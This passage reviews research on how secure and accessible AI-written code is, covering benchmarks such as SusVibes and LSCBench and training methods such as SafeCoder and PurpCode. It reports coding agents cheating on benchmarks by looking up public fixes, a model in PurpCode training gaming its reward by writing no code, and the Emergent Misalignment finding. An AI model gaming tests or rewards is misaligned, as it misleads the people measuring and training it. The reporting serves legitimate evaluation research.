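In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from real Python projects. They built each task from a past change in which a developer had repaired a vulnerability and added tests for it. They took the version just before the repair and had a language model remove the feature containing the flaw and write a request for adding it back. A coding agent then had to write the feature again, and its code had to pass both the project's ordinary tests and the security tests. The average task involves 175 lines of changes in a project of 236,000 lines.

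The agent that wrote working code most often, Claude 4 Sonnet running in a program called SWE-agent, did so for 57.0% of the tasks, but its working code was also secure for 11.8% of them. So 79% of its working code was insecure, even though its instructions included a general reminder to consider security.

One of the failures was in Django, a popular framework for Python websites. The agent had to write the function that checks a password at login. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy check anyway, so that every attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately. Its results were correct, but an attacker could use the timing difference to find out which user names exist.

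These tasks provide little evidence about whether agents are worse than human programmers, because SusVibes includes a task only if the human-written code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests before the repair. That code would score 100% for functionality and 0% for passing both sets of tests.

*SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, recreates the situations in which human developers first introduced a flaw, to make comparisons with people fairer. Its 105 tasks come from 41 C and C++ projects. SecRepoBench, which also tests C and C++, has 318 code-completion tasks from 27 repositories, according to *AuraForge* (2026).

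Newer agents do better on SusVibes, but most of their working code is still insecure. Endor Labs, another security company, runs a leaderboard called the *AI Code Security Benchmark* that uses an extended version with 200 tasks. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* reports that in March 2026, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex program produced working code on 62.6% of tasks and code that was both working and secure on 17.3%. By June, the leader was GPT-5.5 in the coding program Cursor, with 84.9% and 24.0% (Hyrax, 2026), which means about 72% of its working code was insecure.

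Differences of two or three points on this leaderboard mean little. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* estimates that scores are uncertain by about that much, based on repeating a sample of tasks ten times. Agents can also cheat, because the projects and their repairs are public. Endor Labs found agents looking up the repair in a project's version history and added checks to detect this. Hyrax reports confirmed cheating on 38 of the 200 tasks, including 33 where the model remembered the solution from its training.

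Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, also ran current models on SusVibes and found that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. That is a functionality-security gap of about 40 points, compared with 61 points for the leader on Endor Labs' board. The two evaluations used different models and setups, and the difference shows how much results can vary even on nearly the same tasks.

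### A larger test of 2026 agents

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader test, LSCBench, built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability gives three tasks, for a total of 450: the agent must fill in the affected functions, write the affected files from scratch, and rebuild a larger part of the project. The instructions describe what the code must do but never mention security.

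As a control for the exploit tests, the researchers pasted the missing fix into each vulnerable program as a comment, which doesn't change what the program does. They rejected any security test that accepted this version, because it was evidently checking the text of the code instead of attacking the program.

Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest joint pass rate, at 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Fable 5 also handled the same vulnerability most consistently, but it passed all three versions of a task for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities.

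In one task, the agent had to rebuild a feature that imports archives of data written in YAML, a text format for structured data. Kimi K3 wrote a 207-line class and 33 checks of its own to test it. The class passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the standard YAML loader, which lets an uploaded file create almost any kind of object inside the program. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted loader and passed.

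The agents did best on memory safety (avoiding errors such as reading past the end of a list), with a joint pass rate of 34%. They did worst when the program had to withhold information that nobody had said was private, with only 0.7% of attempts passing. Wu and colleagues think that good programmers add a bounds check out of habit, but that deciding what to withhold requires thinking about who will use the program.

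Security experts also examined 20 failed attempts by each agent. They concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, and that Fable 5 did so even more literally. If they are right, this is fairly direct evidence that flaws in training data can reappear in generated code. But 20 failures per model are too few to estimate how often this happens, and experts can't always distinguish memorized code from a coincidental match.

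### Why the rates differ so widely

This table uses one model from each exploit or joint test, chosen because its results are available for both functionality and security:

| Test | What the model writes | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | One function | GPT-4o | 81% | 50% | 38% |
| BaxBench | A small backend | OpenAI o1 | 60% | about 29% | about half |
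| RealSec-bench | A function in a Java project | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16% | under 6% | over 60% |
| SusVibes | A feature in a Python project | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 12% | 79% |
| SusVibes, extended | A feature in a Python project | GPT-5.5 | 85% | 24% | 72% |
| LSCBench | Functions, files or larger parts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 25% | 72% |

The joint pass rates of RealSec-bench and LSCBench differ by a factor of four or more, but their figures in the last column are much closer. A lot of the difference comes from broken code, which counts as a failure in a joint pass rate but often as a success in a test of security alone. In the earlier example of 100 programs, suppose 15 of the 20 broken ones also resist the attack, perhaps because they crash before it can do any harm. Then 67 programs pass the security test. The same model could accurately be called 52% secure (joint passes), 65% secure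 (working code only) or 67% secure (all code).

The choice of tasks matters even more for interpreting these numbers. All of these tests concentrate on situations where a security mistake is likely, and LSCBench deliberately favours vulnerabilities that need large, complicated repairs. Endor Labs overstates its result when it says that over 80% of generated code introduces vulnerabilities "in realistic settings", because its tasks all come from places where a human programmer had already made a security mistake. Much everyday code, such as a function that sorts a list of dates, gives an attacker far less to exploit, and none of these tests estimates the vulnerability rate across all the code that models write.

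Some studies also test code more strictly than others. Pearce and colleagues looked for one weakness per program, while BaxBench uses attacks to test each application for 3.3 types of weakness on average. A program with an independent 80% chance of avoiding each of three weaknesses would avoid all three only 51% of the time.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) used a lenient test in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They removed a piece of code from C and C++ projects and asked agents to replace it. A replacement passed if the project still built and one known attack input no longer caused a crash. Under favourable conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 91% of the time, compared with its joint pass rate of 25% on LSCBench.

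On LSCBench, the joint pass rate stayed level or rose when agents rebuilt a large part of a project instead of filling in a function. GPT-5.6 Sol passed nearly a third of the largest tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the vulnerable design that was there before, while an agent with more freedom can choose a safer one.

Sun and colleagues tested the influence of surrounding code directly by preparing two copies of the project for each of 20 C and C++ tasks. The copies differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety checks. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate was 91% on the copies with the checks and 42% on those without. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average drop was 35 percentage points.

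The effect was much smaller on 96 backend tasks adapted from a successor to BaxBench, where the agent didn't need the existing code to do its work. Secure neighbouring applications raised the joint pass rate of three agents by an average of 4.4 points compared with an empty project, and insecure ones lowered it by 3.4. An agent's vulnerability rate therefore depends partly on the existing code, so a company with a lot of old, insecure code should expect worse results than one with a clean codebase.

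## How the two records compare, and the case for waiting for better models

Generated websites and generated programs both break their standards often, but researchers count the failures differently:

| | Web accessibility | Secure coding |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers count | Page elements with a violation, and success criteria broken | Programs that work, and programs that work and are secure |
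| Who judges | Checkers such as axe-core, occasionally with a few blind testers | Exploit tests in most recent studies, a checker in Veracode's |
| What counts as a pass | No detected violation of any criterion the checkers cover | The program works and resists attacks on one or a few chosen weaknesses |
| Human baseline | 95.9% of popular home pages fail a similar scan | Almost none, and several benchmarks consist of past human mistakes |
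| Commonest failure | Low contrast | Log injection and similar flaws, at least in short functions |

An accessibility score and a vulnerability rate can't be compared directly. For LSCBench, Kimi K3 wrote a 207-line class that used an unsafe YAML loader, and the class failed. If only one line is at fault, 99.5% of the lines are clean, and a formula like the one Huq and colleagues used for websites would give the class a nearly perfect score. If the 90 websites that averaged 88 out of 100 for accessibility were instead graded pass or fail, their pass rate would be zero.

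The odds of passing differ too. A website has to meet all of about 40 automatically tested criteria, and a site with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would pass only 13% of the time. A security test usually looks for far fewer faults, but its designers pick tasks where those faults are likely. The 25% joint pass rate on LSCBench and the 12% pass rate on Microsoft's web pages therefore don't show that models are better at security than at accessibility.

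Comparing two models, or successive versions of one, is much safer within a single test. Comparing models with people is fair if both do the same task and the same tool checks the results, which rarely happens. AIMAC's comparisons of generated pages with real sites meet neither condition. The generated pages were one-page sites written from a short brief, and axe-core counted their violations, while WAVE counted those on the real sites. AIMAC's *Society* page gives an average of 16.0 violations for generated pages on that subject and 46.2 for real sites. Its *Technology and Computing* page gives 9.7 and 41.8.

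The two records have a similar pattern of errors. Models now usually follow the rules when doing so is a common habit applied in one place, such as giving an image a text alternative or passing a name to a database separately from the command. They do worse when the right choice depends on something elsewhere, such as the background colour behind a caption or the origin of the text in a log message.

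### The argument for waiting

The case for waiting is that models will follow both standards as they get better at programming in general, so nobody needs a method aimed at the standards. Something similar has already happened with syntax errors. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the share of generated code without them rose from about 50% in 2023 to over 95%.

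A more capable model also has more ways to get security right. It can work out what a user needs but didn't ask for. A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, can notice and correct a mistake in its draft. In tests by Veracode (2025), the reasoning models GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini wrote secure code 70% and 72% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason. A special fix costs money and may need repeating for every new model, so much of that effort is wasted if the next version will solve most of the problem anyway.

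The comparison with syntax has a weakness. Code with a syntax error doesn't run, so any training that rewards working code also discourages syntax errors. But a vulnerable program usually passes the same functional tests as a secure one, and a page with pale grey text works as well as a page with dark text. Veracode gives this as one reason security has improved so little.

### Seven model families over three versions

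The best evidence for waiting is in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, which came out in October 2026. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families: Google's, OpenAI's and five Chinese families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They tested three successive versions of each family's flagship, plus any smaller, cheaper models released alongside them. The models wrote 380,800 programs in all, 100 per model for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, with no instruction about security.

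In every family, the newest flagship wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first one did. No family closed the functionality-security gap. Among the newest flagships, it ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This table shows how far each family's gap moved from where it started, in percentage points:

| Family | First and newest flagship | Change by middle version | Change by newest version |
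|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3, V4 Pro | −1.1* | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M2.1, M3 | +1.0* | −5.6 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | +0.5* | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −1.4* | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, K2.7 Code | +0.5* | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7* |

*Not statistically significant.

The table doesn't rank the families by how fast they improved, because the periods differ a lot. MiniMax's three versions came out within six months, while OpenAI's span more than two years. OpenAI's gap fell from 30 points for GPT-4o to about 10 for GPT-5, but then stopped shrinking and was 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol almost a year later.

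How quickly Google's models seem to be getting better at security depends on the measure. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. The published figures imply that the share that both worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%. The gap between these shares stayed near 30 points, but the insecure share of working code fell from about 44% to 30%, which benefits anyone using the code. The two models came out two years apart. At the same pace, the gap would take about 20 more years to close, while the insecure share would reach zero in about four. Neither straight-line projection is a reliable forecast.

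Making models bigger doesn't seem to close the gap. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model that came out six months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched its joint pass rate and had a gap 4.8 points narrower. Santos de Moura and colleagues found no significant difference in most comparisons between a flagship model and its smaller counterpart, but where there was one, the smaller model nearly always did worse.

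CWEval is older than most of the models in the study, so newer models may have seen its tasks and solutions in training. If they did, the results exaggerate the improvement, but the newer models' remaining failures are more concerning because they happened despite that exposure.

### What newer models fixed and what they broke

Log injection affected nearly all the working code for the relevant tasks, in every model family and version. HTTP response splitting was almost as persistent and has the same cause. A web server's reply begins with headers, lines of information such as the type of content that follows. If a program copies a user's text into a header without removing the line breaks, an attacker can add headers or even write the page itself. The models' code often checked carefully that a header had the right type, then used its value unchanged. GPT-5 was the main exception, with more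 than half of its working programs secure against response splitting, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain.

Other weaknesses became less common. Every family improved on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach. On cross-site scripting, OpenAI's flagship reached a failure rate of zero, and Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax improved substantially. Qwen's models still failed almost every time, and Moonshot's got worse. This counts against the idea that security follows from general ability. If it did, families that are all good at programming should have fixed roughly the same weaknesses.

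Some weaknesses came back. In one type of task, a program searches a text for something the user specifies. Here is the difference between the older and newer solutions, in simplified form:

```python
# earlier models
return pattern in text

# newest models
return re.search(pattern, text) is not None
```

The first version searches for the exact characters in the user's input. The second treats the input as a regular expression, a compact notation for describing patterns in text. For example, `a+` means one or more of the letter a. Regular expressions make the search more useful, but they also let an attacker choose a pattern that takes an extremely long time to check.

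The pattern `(a+)+$` matches groups of a's that run to the end of the text. If the text is thirty a's followed by an exclamation mark, Python's search tries every way of dividing the a's into groups before it reports that there is no match. There are $2^{29}$ ways to divide all thirty, or more than 500 million. Each additional letter doubles the number, so a very short request can keep a server busy for a long time. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek all got worse on this weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues traced the change to the same cause in each, and in this case the extra capability created the vulnerability.

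Memory errors in C may be a similar case. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues found that all the working solutions GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the relevant tasks read past the end of a list, while none from GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. They attribute this to the newer models' more elaborate code. But CWEval has only one or two tasks for several of the weaknesses it tests, so a jump from 0% to 100% may reflect a change on a single task.

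### Why other studies found less progress

Cannavale and colleagues ran CWEval on four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, Meta's open-weight family. They gave the models ten attempts at each task and estimated the chance that at least one would succeed. On this measure, the latest versions had gaps of 10 points (GPT-5.2), 17.7 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 25.2 points (Llama 4 Scout). Llama's gap had not changed detectably since Llama 3.

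They describe the improvement in GPT and Claude as marginal, at about 5 points. That is roughly the gain from the first version to the second in each family. Across all four versions, their own results show the gap narrowing by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude. They ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off to make it comparable with older models, so users who leave reasoning on may get safer code. "Smarter, but not safer" fairly describes Llama in this study, but not GPT or Claude.

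The results of the two CWEval studies differ mainly on open-weight models, probably because the studies tested different sets of them. Cannavale and colleagues tested only one open-weight family, Llama, while the later study tested five, all of which improved.

Veracode's results show little of this progress. Its average security rate was 55% in the first report, in July 2025, and 56% in the summer of 2026. The test described in Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers four weaknesses and weights them equally. Models already do well on cryptography and SQL injection and very badly on cross-site scripting and log injection. Perfect scores on the first two would raise the overall average to only about 57% if the averages on the other two stayed the same. CWEval covers 31 weaknesses, so progress on path traversal or request forgery raises its scores but has no effect on Veracode's.

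GPT-5 scored about 70% on Veracode's test, which is what a model would score with average results on three of the weaknesses tested and a perfect result on cross-site scripting. OpenAI's flagships also improved greatly on cross-site scripting in CWEval, but Veracode doesn't publish enough detail to confirm that this explains GPT-5's score.

Veracode also doesn't test whether the code works, so it would miss gains in functionality. Those gains account for about half of Google's improvement in joint pass rate on CWEval. If the insecure share of Google's working code had never changed, the rate would still have risen from about 38% to 52% because more of the programs worked.

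The prompts also differ. Veracode avoided variable names that would reveal which text needs cleaning, while CWEval's descriptions indicate where the input comes from. Veracode argues that models fail at cross-site scripting and log injection because of an "architectural limitation" that more training data won't solve. OpenAI's flagship had a zero failure rate on cross-site scripting, which is strong evidence against this, at least for tasks where the prompt makes the source of the text clear.

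Targeted training may explain the jump to 70% and 72% in late 2025, which looks like the best result for waiting in Veracode's series. Veracode suspects that OpenAI had trained those models on security examples, because OpenAI had published their scores in hacking challenges. That is weak evidence, but if the guess is right, the jump supports targeted training more than waiting for general progress. The difference matters a great deal to anyone predicting whether the next model will improve without such training, though not to a company that just wants a safer model. Later results were less encouraging. Veracode found no meaningful gain over GPT-4.1 in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the best model in summer 2026 scored 68%.

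On larger tasks, functionality has improved faster than security. SecurityBrief UK describes a study in which Ilya Kabanov, with funding from the security company Checkmarx, tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They solved 83% to 95% of the coding tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of the newer models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose.

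The SusVibes results show the same thing over time. The leading model's joint pass rate doubled from 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet in 2025 to 24% for GPT-5.5 in June 2026, while the functionality-security gap grew from 45 points to 61. The comparison is approximate because the later test used an extended set of tasks, but one person could still read these numbers as rapid progress and another as a widening gap.

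### Accessibility across model versions

No comparable study of successive models seems to exist for accessibility. Microsoft has repeated its test, but *AI-generated accessibility, an update* explains that the test's scope changed between reports, so the pass rates can't be compared over time. GPT-5.4 Mini did best of the eight models in Microsoft's report, which is further evidence that larger models don't necessarily follow standards better.

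AIMAC's ranking from January 2026 includes several generations of some model families, all tested with the same prompts. Its debt score adds 5 points for a critical type of violation and 2 for a serious one, with progressively less for repeats. A model's debt is the median across its 28 pages. Debt fell from 3.53 for GPT-5.1 Codex to 3.05 for GPT-5.2 Codex. If low-contrast text were the only fault, that would be a drop from five pieces of it on a typical page to three. The best models were therefore already close to a clean scan on simple pages.

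In other families, newer or more expensive models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro came last with a debt of 10.65, while the older and much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 5.42. MiniMax's debt rose from 3.78 for M1 to 4.74 for M2.1. Among Anthropic's models, the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.5, did worst, with a debt of 7.06 compared with 4.47 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its pages contained 810 violations, more than twice the average for all models.

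McErlean and Devon suggest that models face a trade-off between beauty and accessibility as they get better at visual design. This is plausible, since fashionable pages often use pale secondary text. If developers train models to make pages that people find attractive, better models could produce pages with worse contrast. But one ranking isn't enough to separate this effect from other differences between the models.

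In Huq and colleagues' experiment, the choice of model accounted for about a third of the variation in accessibility scores that the other factors didn't explain. Reasoning effort had no detectable effect (p = 0.823, 27 sites). With so few sites, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

Reasoning seems to help more with security than with accessibility. Across Veracode's tests, reasoning models averaged 56% and others 51%. Security may benefit more because a model can often recognise an unsafe query by rereading it, but to tell that a grey is slightly too pale, it has to find both colours and calculate their contrast ratio.

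### What would vindicate waiting

For security, the most convincing result would be new models from several families whose working code resists attack nearly every time, with ordinary prompts and on tasks that were not public when the models were trained. The models would also have to get better at preventing log injection and response splitting, where two and a half years of releases have brought little improvement, and avoid reintroducing weaknesses that earlier versions had overcome.

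A high average would not be enough for large programs. If a project has 100 functions that could each contain a security flaw, and a model gets each one wrong 2% of the time, the project has an 87% chance of containing at least one flaw. None of the models in these studies is close to a 2% failure rate on such tasks.

For accessibility, successive models would have to build whole websites with no detected violations on the same test. None of the 90 sites built by mid-2026 models met that standard. A steady fall in violations per site would be encouraging but not enough. Disabled people would also need to try the sites that pass, because a checker can't detect every barrier.

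Waiting does harm even if these results eventually arrive. Veracode reports that AI writes about half of the committed code in organisations that have adopted coding tools, and much of that code will stay in use after better models appear. According to *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026), WebAIM named AI-assisted coding as a likely contributor to the rise in accessibility errors in 2026. This is an informed guess, because a scan of home pages can't establish who or what wrote them. Some of the pages and programs that models write now will also probably end up in the training data for later models.

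## The case for training the standard into the model

Developers who don't want to wait for better models can fine-tune their current ones to follow a standard more often, even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

People who favour this approach usually argue first that users may not know what to ask for. Someone who wants an agent to build an online shop may never have heard of WCAG or SQL injection, so they won't ask for accessible forms or safe queries. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, describes the aim of training as making security the default "rather than a prompted afterthought".

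Another argument for training is that it happens once, while long instructions and rounds of repair use extra computation on every request. *A11yn* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compares its trained model with a method that repairs each page in several rounds. The repair method used an average of 4,584 extra tokens per request. The paper's settings imply that the model wrote at most about 250 million tokens of practice pages during training, a total the repair method's extra tokens would reach after about 55,000 requests. Updating the weights also takes computation, so the true break-even point is later, but a popular chatbot would pass it quickly.

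Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024), in *HexaCoder*, identify two problems with filtering the corpus so that a model trains only on secure code. Public code is hard to check automatically because so much of it depends on other libraries, and a model that has seen only secure code could still write vulnerable code. Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples, so researchers can check them more carefully.

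Training has practical drawbacks too. It requires access to the model's weights, which most customers of commercial models don't have. Updating a trained model to follow a new version of a standard also takes more than editing a file. When European law moves from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2, for example, a developer may need new training examples for the added criteria.

### Learning from real security fixes

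When a programmer fixes a vulnerability, the project's history keeps the code from before and after the fix. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) used such pairs to train a system called SVEN. The training set contained about 1,600 programs from public repositories, checked by hand because a commit that fixes a flaw often also changes unrelated code. Training on this set worked better than training on about 19 times as many unchecked pairs.

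SVEN learns a prefix without changing the model's weights. The prefix is a short series of numerical vectors that goes into the model before the user's prompt and influences everything the model writes. It works a bit like the instruction "write secure code", but training adjusts its numbers directly, so it isn't limited to what words can express. The prefix is about 0.1% of the model's size.

He and Vechev trained one prefix for secure code and another for vulnerable code. On the lines that a repair had changed, training made the repaired version more likely with the secure prefix and less likely with the vulnerable one. On all other lines, it penalised the prefixes for changing the model's original predictions. This penalty is meant to keep the model good at ordinary programming.

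The secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), from 59.1% to 92.3%. The vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. The model's scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, stayed close to its original scores.

In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) introduced SafeCoder, which adds security examples to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. To find the examples, they searched 145 million commits for signs of a security fix, which left 150,000. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of these and confirmed a fix in 1,211. After removing surplus examples of two very common weaknesses and cleaning the rest, they had 465. Adding SVEN's data brought the total to 1,268 examples covering 25 CWEs. For each example, GPT-4 wrote a request that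 described what the code should do without mentioning security.

One pair concerns RSA, a method of encryption that needs a long enough key:

```python
# vulnerable
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)

# secure
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)
```

Training on these examples minimises two quantities:

$$-\sum_t m_t \log P(s_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sum_t m_t \log\bigl(1 - P(v_t)\bigr)$$

Here $s_t$ and $v_t$ are the tokens of the secure and vulnerable versions, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the request and the code before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that differ between the versions and 0 for the rest, so the model learns only from the code that matters for security.

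Suppose the model gives 1024 a probability of 70% and 2048 a probability of 20%, and treat each number as a single token. The first quantity is −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61 and the second is −log(1 − 0.7) ≈ 1.20. If training moves the probabilities to 5% and 90%, the two quantities fall to about 0.11 and 0.05. Unlike pretraining, this training penalizes the shorter key however common it is in the corpus.

Jingxuan He and colleagues tested SafeCoder on six models with one to seven billion parameters. The share of secure code rose from around 60% to around 90%, while most scores on general tests changed little. CodeLlama-7B went from 66.6% secure after ordinary instruction tuning to 91.2% with SafeCoder, and its HumanEval score fell from 36.8% to 35.9%. Without the mask, the smallest model's code was 79.9% secure instead of 92.1%.

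The improvement was largely limited to the weaknesses in the training data. When He and colleagues tested four of the models on CWEs that SafeCoder had not covered, one improved by almost ten points, two barely changed and one got four points worse. The models seem to have learned particular repairs rather than how to follow a standard. If that is how this kind of training works, a developer needs good examples for every rule that matters.

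The security figures for SVEN and SafeCoder also come from different tasks than the functionality figures, so neither paper gives a joint pass rate.

Researchers are still developing this approach. *DeepGuard* (2026) trains on similar pairs but adds a component that scores each token for security. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) trains two add-ons for the same model, one on secure code and one on vulnerable code.

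### Having models write the examples

Real fixes are too scarce to cover every weakness. Hajipour and colleagues point out that SafeCoder's collection had only 13 examples in C or C++ of writing past the end of a block of memory, one of the most dangerous mistakes in those languages. Their own method, HexaCoder, produces examples to order:

1. A language model sees a few samples of a particular weakness and writes more programs with the same flaw.
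2. CodeQL checks the programs, and only those with the intended flaw go forward.
3. GPT-4 receives each program with CodeQL's report and a hint based on MITRE's advice for that CWE, and repairs it.
4. CodeQL checks the repair. If it finds nothing, the two versions become a training pair.

HexaCoder then fine-tunes the model with LoRA, which saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. Hajipour and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's repairs often imported an extra library, such as one that cleans up text for use in a web page. A model that starts writing below the imports cannot add one, so HexaCoder has the model complete the imports first and then write the rest of the program.

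In tests on four models, this reduced the number of vulnerable programs by 85% in the best case, compared with the baselines. CodeQL both selected the training examples and evaluated the results, so the models may have learned partly to avoid what CodeQL detects.

ProSec goes further by targeting the mistakes of the particular model it trains. It uses descriptions of CWEs to create programming tasks that are likely to lead to vulnerable code, has the model attempt them, and collects the vulnerable answers along with repaired versions. Preference training on these pairs makes each repair more likely relative to the vulnerable answer. ProSec also includes ordinary code in the training data to limit the damage to the model's general ability.

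In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) tried ProSec on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of secure code rose from 64.9% to 75.5% on CyberSecEval, a benchmark scored using only a checker, and general programming scores rose slightly. In the same comparison, SafeCoder did about as well on CyberSecEval but lowered the joint pass rate on CWEval's Python tasks from 48% to 20%.

Developers who generate thousands of vulnerable programs for training have to be careful that the model doesn't learn to imitate them. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a security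 class. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports such answers in up to half of cases for some models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could reverse the effect. SafeCoder and ProSec use vulnerable code as examples of what to avoid, so for those methods the finding is mainly a reason to make sure the examples are labeled correctly.

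### Teaching the rules and rewarding their use

Liu and colleagues object that the earlier methods teach security only implicitly, by showing the model good and bad code. Their method, PurpCode, teaches the model to recall the relevant rule and reason about it before answering. They based it on deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching models the text of its safety rules and then training them to apply those rules with reinforcement learning.

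In the first stage, the model receives a programming request along with the relevant security rules, each illustrated with good and bad code. It writes eight answers, each starting with an analysis of what could go wrong. If a request involves loading a YAML file, for instance, the analysis should include using `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load`, which Kimi K3 mistakenly used on LSCBench. Automatic checks then select an answer that passes, and fine-tuning teaches the model to produce it from the request and a short safety reminder, without the detailed rules.

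In the second stage, the model practises on a much larger set of tasks, including 78,000 security-related coding requests. CodeGuru, Amazon's security checker, examines the code for each of these. At first, Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the checker found nothing wrong and 0 otherwise. The model learned that it could always get the full reward by writing no code, so they changed the scheme:

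| Response to a coding request | Reward |
|---|---|
| Code in which CodeGuru finds no flaw | 1 |
| A refusal, with no code | 0.8 |
| Vulnerable code | 0 |

A refusal still earns a reward of 0.8, because some requests are malicious. On these tasks alone, refusing therefore earns more on average than writing code whenever the chance that the code will be secure is below 80%. If the chance is 70%, for example, writing the code earns 0.7 on average. The training also included ordinary programming problems, where the code had to pass functional tests, and harmless questions about security that the model had to answer. These seem to have kept the model from refusing too often. On 589 harmless coding requests, the final model gave secure code without refusing 93.5% of the time.

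PurpCode can also make training tasks from the text of a rule. Public code contains few violations of some rules, such as those for particular Amazon cloud services, so Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 each rule's documentation and asked it to write code that broke the rule. They then turned that code into requests likely to provoke the same mistake. This method is useful for any written standard with requirements that rarely come up in existing examples.

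In July 2025 the final model, which has 32 billion parameters, wrote secure code for 94.8% of the tasks in CodeLMSec, a benchmark that checks code with CodeQL. The next best model scored 78.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.1%. CodeGuru had supplied the training rewards, so a high score from CodeQL is better evidence than one from CodeGuru would be.

The CodeLMSec score of a smaller version, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 39.6% to 54.7% after the first stage and to 98.4% after the second. On CWEval's Python tasks, which also require working code, its score rose only from 48% to 52%. That is probably one extra task out of 25, since the scores are all multiples of four. Most of the apparent gain in security therefore didn't produce more programs that were both working and secure.

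A newer approach uses a model to supply the reward for security. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* trains this reward model on data from vulnerability detection research and aims to avoid the loss of functionality that it attributes to earlier methods.

University researchers developed SVEN, SafeCoder, HexaCoder, ProSec and PurpCode, and tested them on fairly small open-weight models. Leading AI companies may already do something similar, as Veracode suspects OpenAI did for GPT-5. OpenAI has a suitable method in deliberative alignment, but that doesn't show it uses the method to teach the OWASP rules or WCAG.

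### How A11yn trains a model to write accessible pages

A11yn, from October 2025, applies reinforcement learning to web accessibility. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight coding model, on 6,800 web page requests written by GPT-4o-mini, such as one for a design studio's career page. They needed no examples of accessible pages, because axe-core could score the model's output.

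The training algorithm is Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which PurpCode also uses. For each request, it works like this:

1. The model writes six different pages.
2. A browser loads each page, and axe-core counts the elements with violations. It classes each violation as minor, moderate, serious or critical.
3. Each page receives a reward, which is higher if it has fewer and milder violations.
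4. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the six pages.
5. Training makes the tokens of the better-than-average pages more likely and those of the worse pages less likely.

The reward starts at 2.0 and loses a fixed amount for each violating element, but can't go below zero:

$$r = \max\bigl(0,\; 2.0 - 0.1N_{\text{minor}} - 0.2N_{\text{moderate}} - 0.3N_{\text{serious}} - 0.4N_{\text{critical}}\bigr)$$

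For example, a page with one critical, two serious and three moderate violations loses 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6, so its reward is 0.4.

The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

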